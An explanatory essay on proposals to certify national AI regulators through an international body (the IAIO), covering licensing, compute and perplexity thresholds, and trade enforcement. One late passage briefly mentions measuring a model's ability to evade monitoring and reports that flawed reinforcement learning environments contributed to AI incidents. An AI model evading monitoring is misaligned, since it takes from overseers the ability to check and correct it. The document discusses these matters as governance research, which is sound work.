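# Certifying national AI regulators: a proposal for international AI governance

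## What does it mean to certify a country's AI regulator?

Jurisdictional certification is a proposal for the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). An international body would examine how each country oversees AI and certify those whose laws and regulators meet agreed minimum standards. Other countries would then restrict AI trade with any country that lacks a certificate. No government has founded such a body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the proposal most fully and calls the certifying body the International AI Organization (IAIO).

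### Licences, audits and certificates

A regulator is a public authority with the legal power to enforce rules on an industry. Many regulators issue licences, which give advance permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as flying passengers or, in some proposals, training a very large AI model. An audit checks whether an organization meets written requirements, and certification is the formal finding that it does. An accreditation body, in turn, examines the certifiers and decides whether they are competent to certify.

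Most of this system already exists for companies that work with AI. In December 2023 the ISO and the IEC, which write international technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 on how a company manages its AI. A company that follows it must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The ISO does no inspections itself, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for those bodies. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited one of them, the British Standards Institution.

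Jurisdictional certification applies the same steps to states. The audited organization is a government, and the requirements concern its AI laws and its capacity to enforce them. According to Trager, Kreps and Harack in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail because its rules are too lax or because it does not apply them. Strictly speaking, checking an authority that itself checks companies looks more like accreditation. In forestry, for example, a single accreditation body oversees more than forty certifiers of sustainably harvested wood. The word "certification" can therefore mislead, because an IAIO certificate would contain no finding about any particular company or model.

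The proposal concentrates on frontier AI, by which Trager and colleagues mean general-purpose models, trained on broad data at large scale, that are capable enough to endanger public safety. Regulators need to identify such models early, and a common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In their 2023 report, Trager and colleagues give 10^24 operations as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny, but warn that it would have to change as algorithms make more efficient use of each operation.

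### Where a check can sit

Suppose a laboratory in country A trains a new general-purpose model, and a hospital group in country B wants to buy access to it over the internet. Governments could place a check at the laboratory, at A's regulator or at the border.

A check at the laboratory concerns a particular company and model. Someone tests the model before release, and under developer licensing the company also needs permission to release it. That permission could come from country A's government or, in a more centralized design, from an international agency. The United States currently asks for less. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly disclaims mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

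An international auditor would examine A's regulator without testing the model itself. The auditor would want to know, for instance, whether A's law obliges the laboratory to submit to tests, whether the regulator employs people who can interpret the results, and whether it could stop a release. If A passes, the hospital group in B gets an indirect assurance about the model, because somebody from abroad has checked the authority responsible for it.

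At the border, a government decides whether to allow the trade. B can refuse AI products from certain countries, and A can block exports of models or chips. Governments do use this kind of check, though it is harder to run on software than on timber or aircraft because software crosses borders without passing a customs post. In June 2026, after a US export-control decision, users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access abruptly because of a domestic American decision that Europe had no say in and no right to appeal. Under jurisdictional certification, a border check would depend on whether the other country held a certificate, which both sides could know in advance.

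The IAIO would check each country's regulator, and restrictions at the border would give countries a reason to pass. National authorities would still test laboratories and models, although a state could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf.

### The 2023 report and its authors

The 2023 report came out in late August. It was still forthcoming on 20 August, when Trager discussed it on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023), and a revised version followed on 11 September. Most of its twelve authors are academics and policy researchers, at institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Columbia, Cornell and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked at Microsoft. A note under the authors' names distinguishes the report's contents from their employers'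 views. The Microsoft connection is still relevant because the report argues that large AI companies gain from harmonized rules. A company that sells everywhere saves the cost of adapting its product to each country, and one that faces strict rules at home would like its foreign rivals to face them too.

The proposal was one of many at the time. In May 2023 dozens of leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same month the heads of OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General took the subject to the Security Council in July, while Britain prepared a global summit on AI safety. Other writers wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. *International AI Institutions*,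 a literature review of the period, sorts forty-nine proposals for new bodies into seven models. It also describes alternatives to creating a new body. A government with a large market can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, and states can apply existing international law to AI or give existing organizations more to do.

The reviewers also caution that people who argue from organizations set up decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed since, and that states now tend to extend old arrangements rather than found new ones. This bears directly on the IAIO, since Trager and colleagues took much of its design from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which dates from 1944.

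### Why only civilian AI

The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues still expect military AI to be among the most important things to govern, and they want governments to pursue rules for it in parallel.

The authors start with civilian AI for practical reasons. Private industry produced the vast majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year, while the US government invested an estimated $3 billion. Leading AI states were already debating civilian rules at home, so international rules looked attainable. Arms control is usually slow and often fails, and the authors did not want civilian regulation to wait for it. They also hoped civilian regulation would help somewhat with military AI, since armed forces rely on civilian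 technology and inspectors could try out their methods on companies first.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear than the definition suggests. "Certifying national AI regulators" defines it in one place by who builds a system and for what purpose, and in another by the context in which people use it. The two tests give different answers when an army buys a commercial model, which is civilian by origin and military by use. A certified regulator might then have full authority over the company but very little over what the army does with the model. Such purchases matter a good deal in 2026, because a US presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in national security, which Tanner and colleagues describe, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

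### The case for acting internationally

Much of the argument relies on harms that cross borders. People anywhere can access a model over the internet. A model is also a digital file, so a thief can make an exact copy on an ordinary storage device. Somebody could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another. Because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

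This difference between building and running a model also helps explain why good regulators in the United States and China alone would not be enough. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, figures that Tanner and colleagues repeat. Regulators in those two countries would therefore reach most of the training, but they would have much less control over a copied model running in a third country, where the quality of the local regulator matters.

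Fragmented rules are more of a commercial worry, though they also affect safety. Companies pay to fit their products to each jurisdiction, and regulators struggle to examine a product with a global supply chain unless they can rely on one another's standards. Trager and colleagues want shared minimum standards for risks that every state has reason to fear, above all threats to public safety. Any state could set stricter rules, and the proposal would leave other differences in place. For example, the European Union has cared more about privacy rights than the United States has.

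States may also compete to regulate less. A government that expects looser rules to give its companies an edge has a motive to adopt them, and its rivals then have a motive to follow. Economists and political scientists call this a race to the bottom. Trager and colleagues say it could happen in AI, and Harack (2024) lists it as a "potential" problem in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, a set of slides on the proposal. Events since then are at most weak evidence of such a race. In 2026 the EU deferred its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and the United States chose a voluntary regime for its most capable models. Fear of falling behind may explain both decisions, but so might domestic lobbying or honest doubt about the rules. The argument still matters a great deal to the proposal's design, because a country worried about its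 rivals needs some assurance that they are meeting the same minimum standards.

The IAIO would set standards for national AI regulators, certify the states that reach and maintain full compliance, and help states that ask for assistance. Governments would enforce the standards through national trade laws, which would allow trade in AI products and in inputs such as specialized chips only with certified states. The proposal is modeled on aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, where international bodies already assess states. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and that the trade rules would give others a reason to join.

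### What exists in December 2026

No organization certifies national AI regulators. The existing body closest in name to the proposed IAIO is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists the functions in the treaty, which include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice, but not auditing a member's regulator. Like the IAIO, the organization would deal only with civilian AI. Its agreement takes effect after only three ratifications.

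The United Nations' forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report at the Geneva meeting, and its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. Magliveras found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

A proposal closer to the IAIO has at least entered diplomacy. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Verifying compliance could mean either inspecting companies or auditing regulators, so the call does not endorse jurisdictional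 certification. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

The Security Council took up the subject the next day. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Two months later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (24 November 2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General was still pressing states to put safeguards in place, this time within a year.

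## How would a country earn and keep certification?

Governments would have to agree on what a certificate should cover before any country could apply for one. Under the 2023 report's proposal, regulators in the leading AI states would first share what they know with other governments, exchange technical experts with them and encourage them to create their own AI authorities. A group of aligned states would then found the IAIO. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start this work, and that governments would settle the organization's structure within six months of the summit and leave the standards for later.

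In Trager and colleagues' summary of the proposal, the founding states would use the new organization to agree on the standards and on a process for judging whether a country meets them. Some standards would concern data centres and AI companies, and others would set out what a national regulator must do about those companies.

### Who would set the standards

The IAIO could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Trager and colleagues say it is unclear whether it should belong to the UN, but their outline of the regime describes it as an independent non-profit.

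The proposal's reservations about the UN concern the five permanent members of the Security Council. All five wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) easier to govern. Their interests in AI regulation diverge more, although none of them wants a global catastrophe or wants a small group to be able to threaten one. One of them might also use the IAIO's monitoring to learn what a rival's best companies can do.

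The model for a non-profit is ICANN, which runs the internet's domain name system. Private bodies like it can move quickly, which is useful for rules that will need frequent revision. But they tend to lack legitimacy, and governments that want more influence over ICANN often criticize it for this. The problem would probably be worse for the IAIO. A country could lose access to foreign markets because of an IAIO decision, and a government that failed its audit could easily object that a private organization had no right to judge it.

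In public-private partnerships such as Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, governments sit on the governing body beside companies, charities and unions. At the IAIO, this arrangement would give AI companies a say in what their own licences must require. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainably harvested wood, limits companies' influence by dividing its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

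Trager and colleagues think the IAIO does not need a treaty to give it specific powers, because the pressure on states would come from other countries' trade rules. They point out that ICANN, the ISO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, were all founded without one.

The proposal for the IAIO's board draws on the IAEA, whose statute guarantees board seats to the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in atomic energy. The IAIO could likewise reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time. Other seats would go to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers. Powerful states may demand extra influence as a condition of joining, and weighted voting, permanent seats or a consensus rule could also provide it.

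Reserved board seats would help bring in the countries that matter most to the regime, but would give them the most say over the standards their own regulators must meet. Somebody would also have to rank national AI industries. The United States and China would qualify on almost any measure, but the next few places could depend on whether the board counted chips, models or researchers.

### What the auditors would check

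Once the standards exist, an applicant country would write them into its law, set up or strengthen a regulator, and give the IAIO the information it needs to judge both. Governments could choose their own regulatory mechanism. Trager and colleagues expect a central AI agency to work better than splitting the job among many authorities, partly because a legislature would struggle to write separate rules for every use of AI, but they would not require one.

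The IAIO would then check whether the statutes contain the international standards and whether the regulator has the capacity to enforce them reliably. It would probably also assess results, following the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. FATF assessors check whether a country has the required rules ("technical compliance") and whether those rules work in practice ("effectiveness"), which they judge against eleven defined outcomes.

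Trager and colleagues do not list the equivalent outcomes for AI, and such a list would be hard to write. Assessors can study a regular supply of financial crime investigations and prosecutions, but a country with a single AI laboratory might go years without an enforcement case. The absence of a disaster would also be weak evidence that its regulator was effective, because the accidents the standards aim to prevent should be rare anyway. Auditors would probably have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the regulator noticed a discrepancy in a company's paperwork and how it responded.

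A state that fell short could ask for help. The IAIO would send experts to work at the state's regulator and find assistance from other governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization did this after auditing Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States ran training there.

### The three sample licences

In the 2023 report, Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of domestic rules that the standards might require. A certified state would issue separate licences for AI models, the companies that train them and data centres. The certification procedure would also work with other rules.

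The model licence would apply to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, such as 10^24. Before starting training, a company would have to apply for the licence and tell its regulator how it plans to train the model, on what data and on which hardware, using a standard summary called a model card. The company or an outside party would evaluate the risks the model could pose to society. The regulator would need the technical ability to check that the training took place on the hardware the company had named. After release, the regulator would regulate access to the model and could order security measures against unauthorized copying and against fine-tuning, further training that can change a model's behaviour or remove its safeguards.

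A company that trains models using more than a certain amount of compute would need its own licence. The report gives no figure for this threshold. To get the licence, the company would have to document its past compliance, follow guidance on sharing models and show that its systems are secure.

The data centre licence would apply above a set capacity, such as 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed operator could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project. It would have to account for each of these chips it buys, protect the models on its machines from attack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and could lose its licence.

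The data centre licence makes the other two much easier to enforce, because a laboratory that skips its own licences still has to find chips somewhere. But the sample thresholds leave a gap. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for a leading chip of 2023, a thousand of them would complete 10^24 operations in about 29 days. An operator with slightly fewer chips could therefore host a frontier training run in a month without a licence. A company could also divide one run among several small sites. Trager and colleagues anticipate such splitting and suggest that regulators consider how close together and how well connected the chips are. They add that a limit on total operations per second may work better than a limit on the number of chips.

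In addition to licences, Trager and colleagues want legislators to make companies liable for harm, because existing law may not cover it. In the United States, for instance, a victim may have trouble even establishing the right to sue.

### Borrowed inspectors and a register of chips

A small country may find it very hard to hire people who can inspect a frontier laboratory, even if it can easily copy a licensing law. The firm-monitoring service is meant for such countries. At a state's request, IAIO staff would examine the companies under that state's jurisdiction and report whether they comply. The state would keep the power to punish violations, and it would save the cost of building a technical agency, updating it as standards change and protecting the sensitive data it collects.

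Other countries could gain too, since IAIO inspectors would apply similar standards everywhere and have less reason than a home regulator to favour a national champion. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. People would trust an inspection by the building's owner less.

The service also creates a conflict of interest. When a country that uses it comes up for certification, the IAIO would be judging inspections by its own staff. Trager and colleagues suggest that certifying such countries might cost less, which is plausible, but an auditor can also save money by trusting colleagues too readily. The proposal does place certification and firm monitoring in different organs of the IAIO, but both would answer to the same governing body, which might elect their staff for limited terms.

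The IAIO could also keep a register of the location and ownership of AI chips, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. Each chip would carry a unique hardware identifier. The register is optional, but it would give auditors a source of information besides the applicant government. If it showed 5,000 chips in a country whose regulator had licensed data centres with only 2,000, the auditors could ask about the other 3,000.

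### An invented application

Arvenia, an imaginary mid-sized country, has one AI laboratory and two data centres. The larger data centre has 2,500 specialised chips and the smaller one has 600, so only the larger needs a licence under the sample threshold. Arvenia's parliament has written all three licences into law and created an AI authority that can fine companies and stop a release. The laboratory has declared and completed one training run of 3 x 10^24 operations. Arvenia now applies for certification.

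The IAIO's auditors read the statute and find that it contains everything the standards require, then ask the authority how it supervised the training run. According to the larger data centre's report, the laboratory used all 2,500 chips for 70 days. Each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, so together they perform 10^18 a second and should have finished the declared run in about 35 days. In 70 days they could have performed about 6 x 10^24 operations.

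The laboratory may have had an innocent reason for the extra time, or it may have trained a second model in secret. Nobody at the authority had compared the two documents or could interpret the data centre's logs. Arvenia therefore fails on its capacity to enforce the law, although the law is sound.

Arvenia asks for the firm-monitoring service. IAIO engineers examine the logs and find that hardware faults had forced the laboratory to restart the run, which explains the missing weeks. They agree to check future runs as they happen. Before a country can pass, Trager and colleagues also require a credible connection between the IAIO's monitoring and the state's own enforcement, so Arvenia's parliament obliges the authority to respond to any IAIO finding within a fixed time. The auditors return, test the new arrangement and certify Arvenia.

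The smaller data centre remains outside the licensing system. Its 600 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about seven weeks. The laboratory would still need a licence for the model, but the operator would not have to report the run.

### Why a fixed compute threshold ages

Regulators like training compute as a trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins and an inspector can check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. But it is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and developers need less of it to reach the same capability as they find better algorithms and data.

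Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^24 / 6^3, or about 4.6 x 10^21, in three years. Arvenia's small data centre could do that many in a little over five hours. To keep catching the same capability, a regulator would have to halve the threshold every four or five months.

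Other evidence suggests a slower pace. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

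| Years from now | Operations needed at 6 times a year | Operations needed at 1.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.7 x 10^23 | 5.3 x 10^23 |
| 2 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 2.8 x 10^23 |
| 3 | 4.6 x 10^21 | 1.5 x 10^23 |

The slower rate comes from small experiments, of at most 10^19 operations, and leaves out whatever companies keep secret. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might save only a tenth of the computing at 10^20 operations but three quarters of it at 10^25. Small experiments would then understate progress at the frontier. By the same logic, a rate measured on large models would understate the computing needed to reproduce an old capability in a small run, so 4.6 x 10^21 is probably too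 low. Even at the slower rate, a threshold set today would be almost seven times too high in three years.

Lowering the threshold to 4.6 x 10^21 operations would start to bring universities and small firms under a licensing system designed for a few large companies, because a hundred chips could cross that threshold in a day and a half.

Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep the threshold up to date by estimating efficiency from the compute used for various models and their benchmark scores. Regulators would not need to learn the algorithms, which companies would want to protect as trade secrets. Every certified state would still have to adopt each revision. A country that wrote the threshold into a statute could fall out of full compliance whenever the IAIO changed it, so it would do better to let its regulator set the threshold.

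Compute thresholds also miss progress made after pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that these techniques yield different amounts of capability for the same compute. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore have quite different capabilities.

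Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed these models. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

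### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with a different shared measure, perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

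Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better. Unlike a count of operations, the score improves when algorithms improve, so it would not become outdated in the same way.

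Under the OpenAI proposal, laboratories would agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and would show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Their proposal is for laboratories and does not include certifying states, but an IAIO could use the same measure in its standards and have national regulators check compliance.

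Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from different test configurations. Those differences make small gaps unreliable but do not affect comparisons of loss among OpenAI's own models.

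Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. They could then stay under a limit with almost no downside. An honest company might respond to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

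Perplexity is also falling quickly, in ways researchers do not yet understand. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of the models' capabilities have not accelerated to match. The same drop in perplexity may therefore reflect a large gain in capability in one year and a small one in another.

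Timing is another problem for a national regulator, because the sample licence requires an application before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's perplexity. A developer could forecast the score, but the regulator would have to trust the forecast. Countries would also need a common test text, and a developer that obtained it could train on it. Compute looks more useful for deciding which projects a regulator should examine, and tests of the finished model look more useful for deciding what the developer may do with it.

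Kaplan's suggestion fits that division fairly well. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research, and would place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. An IAIO that adopted these measures would need reliable tests for them, and auditors who could tell whether a national regulator had run those tests properly.

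### Rules nobody has written

The 2023 report does not specify how often the IAIO would audit a country. The interval matters more in AI than in industries that change more slowly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves about 1,300-fold in four years, and a regulator that passed an audit four years ago might understand very little of what it now supervises. Frequent audits would cost more and take up the time of the few people qualified to audit or regulate AI.

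Certification requires "full compliance", but Trager and colleagues do not explain how the IAIO would measure it. Auditors can check fairly easily whether a statute contains a required provision, but effectiveness comes in degrees, and hardly any regulator is fully effective. A strict reading of the standard might exclude some of the founding states. A looser reading would require a score or a list of tolerable faults, and governments would bargain over either.

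Because a state must maintain compliance, it can presumably lose its certificate. The report sets out no procedure for suspension, no warning period and no body to hear an appeal. Arvenia's authority might lose its budget two years after certification, and Arvenia might then lose its certificate. Its trading partners, which accept products only if the AI behind them comes from a certified state, would need to know whether they could still accept products that use a model the laboratory trained while the certificate was valid. Arvenia would want an independent body to hear its case, especially if a commercial rival held one of the reserved seats on the board.

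The design also assumes that each applicant has one government in charge of AI. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. If the IAIO certified the Union as a whole, one weak national authority might put the certificate at risk for all 27 countries. The IAIO could instead certify each member separately, but products from a member that failed could still reach the others because goods move freely within the single market. Federal countries raise a similar problem when a state or province has its own AI law, because the national government applying for the certificate may have no power to correct a failure there.

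## How would other countries enforce certification, and would trade law allow it?

The 2023 report proposes that each participating state write trade restrictions into its own law and apply them to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues call this conditional market access. Enforcement would depend on these restrictions because the IAIO could not itself fine a state or close a laboratory.

### What governments would restrict

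An import rule would let companies import or sell an AI product only if every jurisdiction in its supply chain was certified. The 2023 report words this rule in several ways, some much broader than others. In one version, a government would ban goods whose supply chains integrate AI from uncertified states. In another, any AI used to develop the product must have been trained in a certified state. A car containing no AI could fail that broader test if its engineers had designed the door handles using a model trained in an uncertified state. A customs officer could not discover this by inspecting the car, so the rule would depend on tracing AI through supply chains.

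Under the export rules, certified states would refuse to sell AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them models and finished products. Trager and colleagues describe the certificate as necessary for these exports but not sufficient, because governments already restrict chips for other reasons. A country could pass its audit and still be unable to buy the chips it wanted, which reduces the reward for passing.

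Governments have some experience with such rules. The members of the Australia Group, for example, coordinate their controls on materials that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, many of which are ordinary chemicals and laboratory equipment. Such groups share information about sensitive sales and have a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer refused by one member cannot easily buy from another. National law can also rely directly on an international standard. China recognizes a foreign flight crew licence only if the rules behind it meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the United States can ban airlines whose home regulators it rates poorly.

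A government could go further and trade only with countries that let the IAIO, or a leading state, inspect their companies. Trager and colleagues list this as an option but expect it to be controversial, because one country would be applying its law inside another. The requirement might also undermine the certification scheme, because a certificate is worth less if it no longer secures market access.

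### The enforcement clause

In the basic version of the proposal, the founders would only ask certified states to adopt these restrictions. The enforcement clause would make the restrictions compulsory. After some lead time, a state that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate.

Trager and colleagues offer the clause as an answer to free riding. A state that punishes another gives up trade while every other state shares the benefit, so each government prefers to leave the job to others, and often nobody does it. Under the clause, every member's law would impose restrictions by default, and governments that wanted to avoid them would have to spend political capital on changing the international rules. Avoiding enforcement would then require collective action, which Trager and colleagues say reverses the usual logic "to some extent".

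Some invented numbers show why the qualification is needed. Suppose that restricting trade with an uncertified country costs a member $1 billion a year and brings it $0.3 billion worth of extra safety. With no other incentive, the member would not restrict trade. Now suppose it also earns $40 billion a year from trade with certified states, which it would lose if it lost its certificate. Ignoring the clause saves it $0.7 billion, or 1.75 per cent of $40 billion, so it should comply if it sees more than a 1.75 per cent chance that ignoring the clause would lose it the certificate. But if the uncertified country is a huge market, and restricting trade with it costs $30 billion, the chance has to be above 74 per cent.

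To carry out that threat, the IAIO's auditors would also have to notice that a member was ignoring the clause, and the organization would have to withdraw that member's certificate. The remaining members would then have to cut off a country whose supervision of its own AI might be excellent. They could probably do this to a small state, but it would be very hard with a large one. A member could also keep the statute on its books but tell its customs service to enforce it loosely.

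The clause makes the regime harder to launch because the founders need more political will, although Trager and colleagues point out that politicians could present it to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem. Their larger warning is that if a key state left, others might follow, and the agreement would fall back to its weaker version, if it survived at all. The departure of a few important markets might be enough to cause this. They are still fairly optimistic, because some of the International Maritime Organization's rules require enforcement through domestic law and have worked well.

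### When would a state join, and when would it leave?

The following calculation, which uses invented figures, shows how a cascade could start. Suppose a state joins if the export revenue it would otherwise lose exceeds the cost of compliance plus whatever it gains from lax rules.

Arvenia, the imaginary applicant from the licensing example, sells AI products worth $10 billion a year abroad: $5 billion to Magna, a very large market, $3 billion to Castria and $2 billion to Dorland. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost Arvenia $3 billion a year. It would also give up $4 billion a year that it earns from lax rules, perhaps by attracting laboratories that want to avoid supervision. If all three countries accept only certified products, Arvenia loses $10 billion a year by staying out and $7 billion by joining, so it joins.

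Then Magna leaves the regime and buys from anyone again. Arvenia's certificate now protects only its $5 billion in sales to Castria and Dorland. That is less than $7 billion, so Arvenia gives up the certificate.

Castria and Dorland have lower costs, and their decisions depend on the enforcement clause. Without it, they can stay certified and still sell to Magna. The clause would require them to stop selling AI products to Magna to stay certified, so each must subtract those sales from the revenue that the certificate protects. Castria sells $5 billion to Magna, $2 billion to Arvenia and $5 billion to Dorland. Dorland sells $5 billion to Magna, $1 billion to Arvenia and $5 billion to Castria.

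| State ($ billion a year) | Compliance cost plus gain from lax rules | Revenue protected while Magna is certified | Revenue protected after Magna leaves, without the clause | Revenue protected after Magna leaves, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Castria | 4 | 12 | 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Dorland | 3 | 11 | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

Without the clause, Arvenia leaves but Castria and Dorland stay, because each still sells the other $5 billion a year. With the clause, all three leave. The clause held the group together while Magna was a member, but it makes membership too expensive once Magna has gone. Castria and Dorland could save their agreement by dropping the clause quickly. Trager and colleagues describe this kind of fall to a weaker version.

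Revenue exaggerates what a country has at stake. A company that loses a foreign customer can often find another, so losing $10 billion in sales might cost Arvenia's economy only $3 billion, in which case Arvenia would not have joined. But the calculation also understates Arvenia's reasons to join, because it leaves out the chips that an uncertified Arvenia could no longer buy and the safety its people would gain from better regulation. Import rules give no reason to join to countries that don't export AI, so only export controls would put pressure on them, even though somebody could run a stolen model there as easily as anywhere else.

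### What the evidence on treaties shows

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, as evidence that trade pressure works, but the study supports a narrower claim than either of the two they make. They claim that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to produce their intended effects. In a footnote they go further and say that agreements are most likely to succeed if they contain enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws.

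In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes ten years of work in which the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to combine. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

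The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, so they could compare studies of child labour with studies of trade flows. But a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and it can rise just because a study has a larger sample, so it is not a good guide to how much difference a treaty made.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, covers six policy areas and reports that only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. The researchers associated one of these, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, with social as well as economic effects, including less child labour and easier migration. But these treaties are about trade and finance themselves, so the finding does not show whether a safety agreement works better when governments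 attach trade penalties to it.

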